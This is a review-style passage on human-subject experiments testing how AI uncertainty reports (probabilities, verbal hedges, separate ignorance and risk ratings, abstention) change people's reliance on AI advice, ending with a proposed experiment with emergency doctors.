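Even one uncertainty figure can improve people's decisions if it is accurate. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to classify individuals from short descriptions, for example by deciding whether a student would pass or fail a class. Some participants worked alone, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a chart of its estimated probability. The prediction improved decisions a great deal. Adding the probability improved them a little more, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if showing the probability had no effect). Seeing the probability also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right, and it didn't slow them down.

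A follow-up experiment with 600 people compared showing a single probability with showing a distribution. The researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each description and recorded the model's probability for each. This produces a limited kind of second-order distribution, since it shows how sensitive the model is to small changes in the input rather than how much the model has learned. People who saw the distribution were no more accurate than those who saw a single probability (p = 0.60). The betting argument for a single probability predicts this result, since participants had to choose between two answers immediately.

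These participants saw better uncertainty figures than most users will get, because Marusich and colleagues checked the quality of the figures against the correct answers before showing them. The researchers warn that worse figures might not help. In the first experiment, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the model's probabilities were more accurate than the model, so the others would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction.

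Uncertainty expressed in words can have a larger effect than uncertainty expressed in numbers, though not always for the intended reason. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. For some groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

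| What people saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with hedges like "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with hedges like "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |

When the AI said "I'm not sure", people's accuracy rose by almost 9 points, mainly because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. But they still did slightly worse than people who had no AI and nearly always searched the internet. People's own research led to the right answer about three quarters of the time, while the AI was right only half the time, so anything that encouraged more research was likely to help. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same hedges might have lowered accuracy.

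The experimenters attached the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was wrong. People in the "I'm not sure" group searched the internet more often after a hedged answer (34% of the time, compared with 23%). But they were about as accurate on hedged answers (76%) as on unhedged ones (74%), and more accurate on both than the group that saw no hedges (64%). The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general.

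"I'm not sure" places the doubt in the speaker, like a report of ignorance, while "It's not clear" places it in the subject matter, which is closer to risk. Kim and colleagues meant to compare a personal with an impersonal voice, not two sources of uncertainty. The impersonal hedges had no significant effect on accuracy, but the group given them didn't differ significantly from the group given personal hedges.

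A hedge can help people choose what to doubt only if it appears where the AI is likely to be wrong. For *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a human describes a piece and an AI picks it out and places it. When people could read only the AI's usual brief message, they accepted 78% of its wrong placements and did no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones. When the message described the piece precisely and added a hedge to the wrong placements, they accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

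The experimenters knew which placements were wrong and hedged those. They also tested hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, which separated wrong placements from right ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55. People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

### How much weight advice deserves

For someone who combines a model's estimate with their own, the correct response to ignorance is very different from the correct response to risk.

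Suppose a person and a model both estimate the price of a house from the same facts. The price equals the average for houses of that description plus some luck in the sale. Let v be the variance of the person's error about the average, e the variance of the model's error about it (its ignorance), and r the variance of individual prices around the average (the risk). If the two errors are independent and the person gives the model's estimate a weight of w, the expected squared error is

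w²e + (1 − w)²v + r,

which is smallest when w = v/(v + e). Risk adds to the error, but no choice of weight can reduce it, so it drops out of the answer. A person should trust the model less when it is ignorant, but erratic prices are no reason to trust it less, because the person's own guess is exposed to the same luck.

In the table, the person's own error has a standard deviation of $40,000, and the first three columns are also standard deviations.

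| Model's ignorance | Risk | Total uncertainty | Best weight on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 | 80% |
| $40,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 | 50% |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 | 80% |

The last two rows have the same total uncertainty, so a model that reported only a price range would give the same impression in both cases. If the two cases were equally common, someone who saw only the range would do best with a weight of 62%. Knowing which case applied would lower their average squared error by only about 3%, even if they used that information perfectly. A person who can pay for an appraisal may gain much more from knowing this.

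The formula assumes that the person has no information that the model lacks. A buyer who has walked through the house may know about a new kitchen that is missing from the data. The buyer can then predict part of what the model counts as risk, and should rely more on their own estimate than the formula implies.

### Direct tests of ignorance and risk

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on house prices, each with 80 people. Participants guessed a house's price from four facts, such as the number of bedrooms, then saw an AI's price range and could revise their guess. The researchers measured how much weight each person gave to the range's midpoint. For example, someone who guesses $300,000, sees a range centered on $400,000 and revises to $350,000 has given the midpoint a weight of 0.5.

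In one experiment, half the participants were told that the range reflected "data uncertainty", meaning risk, and the other half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty", meaning ignorance. Both groups relied on the advice less as the range widened. The label made no significant difference to how much they relied on it (p = 0.95). Reliance fell somewhat faster with the ignorance label, as it should under the formula, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.08).

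Participants who ignored the label were not making a mistake, because the label was unrelated to how good the advice was. The advice was simulated, and under either label the middle of each range missed the true price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty. If the stated uncertainty was 40%, the estimate was 30% off.

In the other experiment, everyone saw a price range, and half the participants also saw separate ratings for risk and ignorance, from "very low" to "very high". Adding the ratings hardly changed the average weight participants gave the advice, which was 0.475 with the range alone and 0.446 with the ratings (p = 0.315). Among people who saw the ratings, very high risk lowered the weight by 0.27 compared with very low risk, and very high ignorance lowered it by 0.24. They responded about equally to both, although under the formula only ignorance should affect the weight.

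An exploratory analysis found one difference between the groups. When uncertainty was high, people who saw the ratings were more likely to reject the advice outright. After correction for multiple tests, the result was significant for high risk (p = 0.026) but not quite for high ignorance (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues suggest that the ratings led people to evaluate the advice more critically. If so, they were sometimes critical for the wrong reason, since high risk alone doesn't justify rejecting a model's estimate in favor of one's own.

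People also moved much less toward the middle of the AI's range when their first guess fell inside it. A wide range is more likely to contain that guess, so a very uncertain model can make people less willing to revise it.

*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 participants predicted health insurance costs. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with showing a prediction alone, but uncertainty from randomness in the data reduced it more than uncertainty from the model's limited knowledge. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), an earlier summary of what appears to be the same experiment, adds that low uncertainty of either kind raised trust.

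According to the formula, people who know no more than the model should do the opposite. They may take "the outcome is random" as a reason not to bother with predictions, and "the model has seen few such cases" as an ordinary limitation, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

None of these results shows whether the distinction led to better decisions. Holstein and colleagues state that they did not examine whether people's reliance was appropriate or improved their estimates. Asrzad and colleagues report findings on reliance, satisfaction and perceived usefulness, not accuracy. Whether a fall in reliance is good or bad depends on whether the advice is worse or better than the person's own judgment.

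The house-price participants were also unlike most professional overseers. They were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, and nobody had checked whether they knew anything about house prices. But they had to pass a test on what the kinds of uncertainty meant, so they probably understood the terms better than an ordinary user would. They could not pay for an appraisal or hand a difficult house to someone else, and the distinction should matter most when overseers have such options.

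### A probability with a confidence level beside it

Some institutions have long reported likelihood and confidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one scale for how likely an outcome is and another for its confidence in a finding, which it bases on the evidence and on how far experts agree. US intelligence analysts also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the assessment, and under their official standards they should not put both in the same sentence, to avoid confusion.

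There is good reason to worry that the distinction will confuse overseers. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) tested two-part reports like these on members of the public. Participants played an electric grid operator deciding whether to shut off a power line before high winds started a wildfire. They saw a chart of forecast wind speeds, sometimes with a caption giving the forecasters' confidence as low or high.

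A correct decision earned 5 cents. Shutting off the power cost 2 cents, and leaving it on when the wind exceeded the limit cost 10 cents. If p is the chance that the wind exceeds the limit, leaving the power on is worth 5(1 − p) − 10p cents on average, and shutting it off is worth 5p − 2. Shutting it off is therefore better when p is above 35%.

In the first experiment, with 296 people, low confidence pushed decisions toward the middle. A low-confidence caption made people more likely to shut off the power when the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, and less likely when it was 50% or 75%. Both changes moved people away from the choice that paid best. High confidence made little difference except when the chance was 95%.

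The participants did not separate the two judgments, but whether that was a mistake depends on what "low confidence" means. If the 25% already accounts for the weak evidence, low confidence should not change a decision that has to be made now. But if forecasters took the 25% from a model they distrust, and the event happens 40% of the time after such forecasts, the real chance is above the 35% threshold and shutting off the power is correct. Fygenson and colleagues do not settle how much the stated confidence should affect the decision. The payoffs in their experiment followed the charted probabilities, so ignoring the caption paid best.

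A two-part report should therefore state whether its probability already allows for the low confidence. Otherwise some readers will adjust it a second time, and others won't make an adjustment that the forecasters expected.

A follow-up with 314 people added medium confidence and showed some of them colored, blurred or transparent symbols instead of captions. The results were broadly similar, and the symbols worked about as well as text. But the effect of medium confidence did not consistently fall between those of low and high, so readers may not treat the three levels as evenly spaced. People who read climate or intelligence assessments professionally may do better than members of the public playing for small sums, but they face the same ambiguity when a report doesn't say how its two judgments are related.

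### Showing where the doubt lies

A language model may be surer of some claims in its answer than of others, so showing the uncertainty of each part might help people choose which claims to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this on 192 people, using eight hard medical questions like those of Kim and colleagues. One group saw the AI's answers with no uncertainty shown. The other groups saw one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, one for each reasoning step, or shading on the uncertain words.

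None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% when no uncertainty was shown, 62% with one figure for the whole answer, and 65% with either of the more detailed displays. These differences were not statistically significant. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time instead of 67%.

More worryingly, people checked the AI's answers less when they saw uncertainty figures for each reasoning step. They opened the AI's links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty figures. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. This group still searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong (34% of the time) as when it was right (16%), but that was not enough to raise their accuracy.

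This result matters for proposals that models should explain why they are unsure. Such explanations are supposed to lead people to the right check, but a diagram of arguments with a percentage on each can give the impression that someone has already done the checking. The result doesn't show that every such display is a bad idea, because the figures came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates. Each level of detail also had a different estimation method and screen design, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail.

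Trained users may need less help, but they too can be given more information than they can use. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice from an AI, with either no information about the AI's uncertainty, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both moderate and large amounts improved participants' understanding of the system and their cognitive load, and these improvements accounted for effects on appropriate reliance. A large amount did not make the system seem more transparent. Jaki and colleagues recommend a moderate amount. The study compared amounts of information, so it does not show whether separating ignorance from risk helps.

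### When the AI gives no advice

An AI can also report ignorance by declining to advise. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. In the study, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For roughly half of them, the AI always gave advice. The others learned that it would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and for two of the decisions they saw only "No advice available."

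Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

| How people rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

People who considered themselves skilled became more willing to take advice from an AI that sometimes withheld it. The others became slightly less willing, but that change was not statistically significant on its own. Wolczynski and colleagues explain the difference by saying that confident users find it tiring to weigh every recommendation against their own judgment.

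The abstentions were random and the advice was always sound, so withholding it prevented no errors. The effect came from how the system presented itself. The choice of comparison may also have exaggerated the effect. In cases where one group saw no advice, the comparison group was told to choose a different but equally good option, even if they had already chosen well. That could annoy a confident user and make an AI that abstains look better.

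Professionals probably tend to think of themselves as skilled, so a model that sometimes abstains might make them more receptive to its advice, whether or not it abstains on the right cases. A developer overseeing the model therefore could not conclude from a rise in advice acceptance that the model was reporting its ignorance accurately.

### What counts as a bad decision

Many studies of how people use AI advice cannot show that participants decided badly, because the participants didn't have enough information to decide well. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 such studies. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants a well-defined decision problem in any version of the experiment.

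In a well-defined problem, researchers tell participants what they can choose, what might happen and how each combination of choice and outcome will be scored. Participants also get enough information to work out how likely each outcome is. An ideal reasoner with the same information could find the best choice, so researchers can compare participants' choices with that one.

One of the paper's examples is deciding whether to book a flight that may be late. Booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses 50 cents if it is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. With these payoffs, booking is the better choice when the chance of a delay is below about 36%. Someone who sees a 30% chance and books has decided well, even if the flight turns out to be late.

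Now suppose participants know only that a model predicts a delay and that it is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of on-time flights. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80% and they should not book. If only 10% are late, the chance is about 31% and they should book. Participants who don't know how common delays are can't work out whether to book, so a researcher has no basis for blaming them for following the model too often or too seldom.

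The studies of uncertainty reports have similar gaps. The house-price experiments gave a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants, which can reward a bold guess over a careful one. Kim and colleagues paid a flat $5, so participants had to decide how much effort a correct answer was worth. The wildfire experiment comes closest to a well-defined problem, with clear payoffs and probabilities, but it doesn't define what low confidence implies about the wind.

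Such studies can still describe behavior. Knowing that people open fewer links when they see a figure for each reasoning step is useful, whatever the ideal number of links is. But overseers need to know whether a report leads to better decisions, and that requires a standard for what makes a decision better.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A stronger test would give a real model's uncertainty estimates to trained people who can pay for a check, and score the results. For example, emergency doctors could read scans with the help of a model whose training had finished before the experiment. For each scan, a doctor would either decide whether disease was present or pay for a specialist's reading. Every scan would have a confirmed diagnosis and readings from several specialists, so the experimenters would know what a check was worth in each case.

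All the doctors would see the scan and the model's probability of disease. Four groups would differ in what else they saw:

- nothing more
- the model's estimate of its own ignorance
- an estimate of how much a specialist's reading would improve the decision
- an ignorance estimate taken from a different scan with the same probability

The swapped estimates would serve as a placebo. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, even random hedges made people more accurate, probably by making them more careful. If doctors did as well with swapped estimates as with real ones, the benefit would come from caution rather than from knowing which cases the model lacked information about.

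The doctors could score 1 point for each correct decision and lose 0.1 points for each check. As Hullman and colleagues recommend, the same rule should be used to set the doctors' pay and to analyze the results. The doctors would also need to know how common the disease was among the scans. Before the test, they would practice on cases with known results to learn how often a check helped at each level of reported ignorance.

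The experimenters should first simulate the experiment to find the best possible score. In the earlier example with equal numbers of blurred scans and rare conditions, a perfect ignorance signal added 0.05 points per scan.

Real doctors would probably capture only part of such a gain. If they captured half, they would gain 0.025 points per scan. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small, an experiment would need about 5,000 decisions in each group, such as 50 doctors reading 100 scans each. Allowing for differences between doctors would raise that number. The experiments on house prices, with 80 people each, were far too small to detect an effect of this size on decision quality. Scoring each choice by its average payoff over several specialists' readings, instead of by a single reading, would reduce the noise and the number of decisions needed.

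The gain might be smaller still because doctors can see the scans. A doctor who notices that an image is blurred doesn't need the model to report that its uncertainty is mostly risk. The report should help most when doctors can't see why the model is uncertain, as with a sharp image of a condition that was rare in the training data. The test should therefore include enough cases of both kinds to compare them.

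If the ignorance estimates did not help, the experimenters could investigate why by asking doctors for their own probability of disease and how much they expected a check to help. The answers would distinguish doctors who misread the report from those who understood it but chose badly. Better displays or training might help the first group, and clearer instructions about the costs might help the second.

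The experimenters should also give the same figures to a fixed rule that decides when to pay for a specialist. If the rule scored higher than the doctors did with any of the reports, the ignorance estimate would be more useful as an input to software that calls in the specialist than on the doctor's screen.
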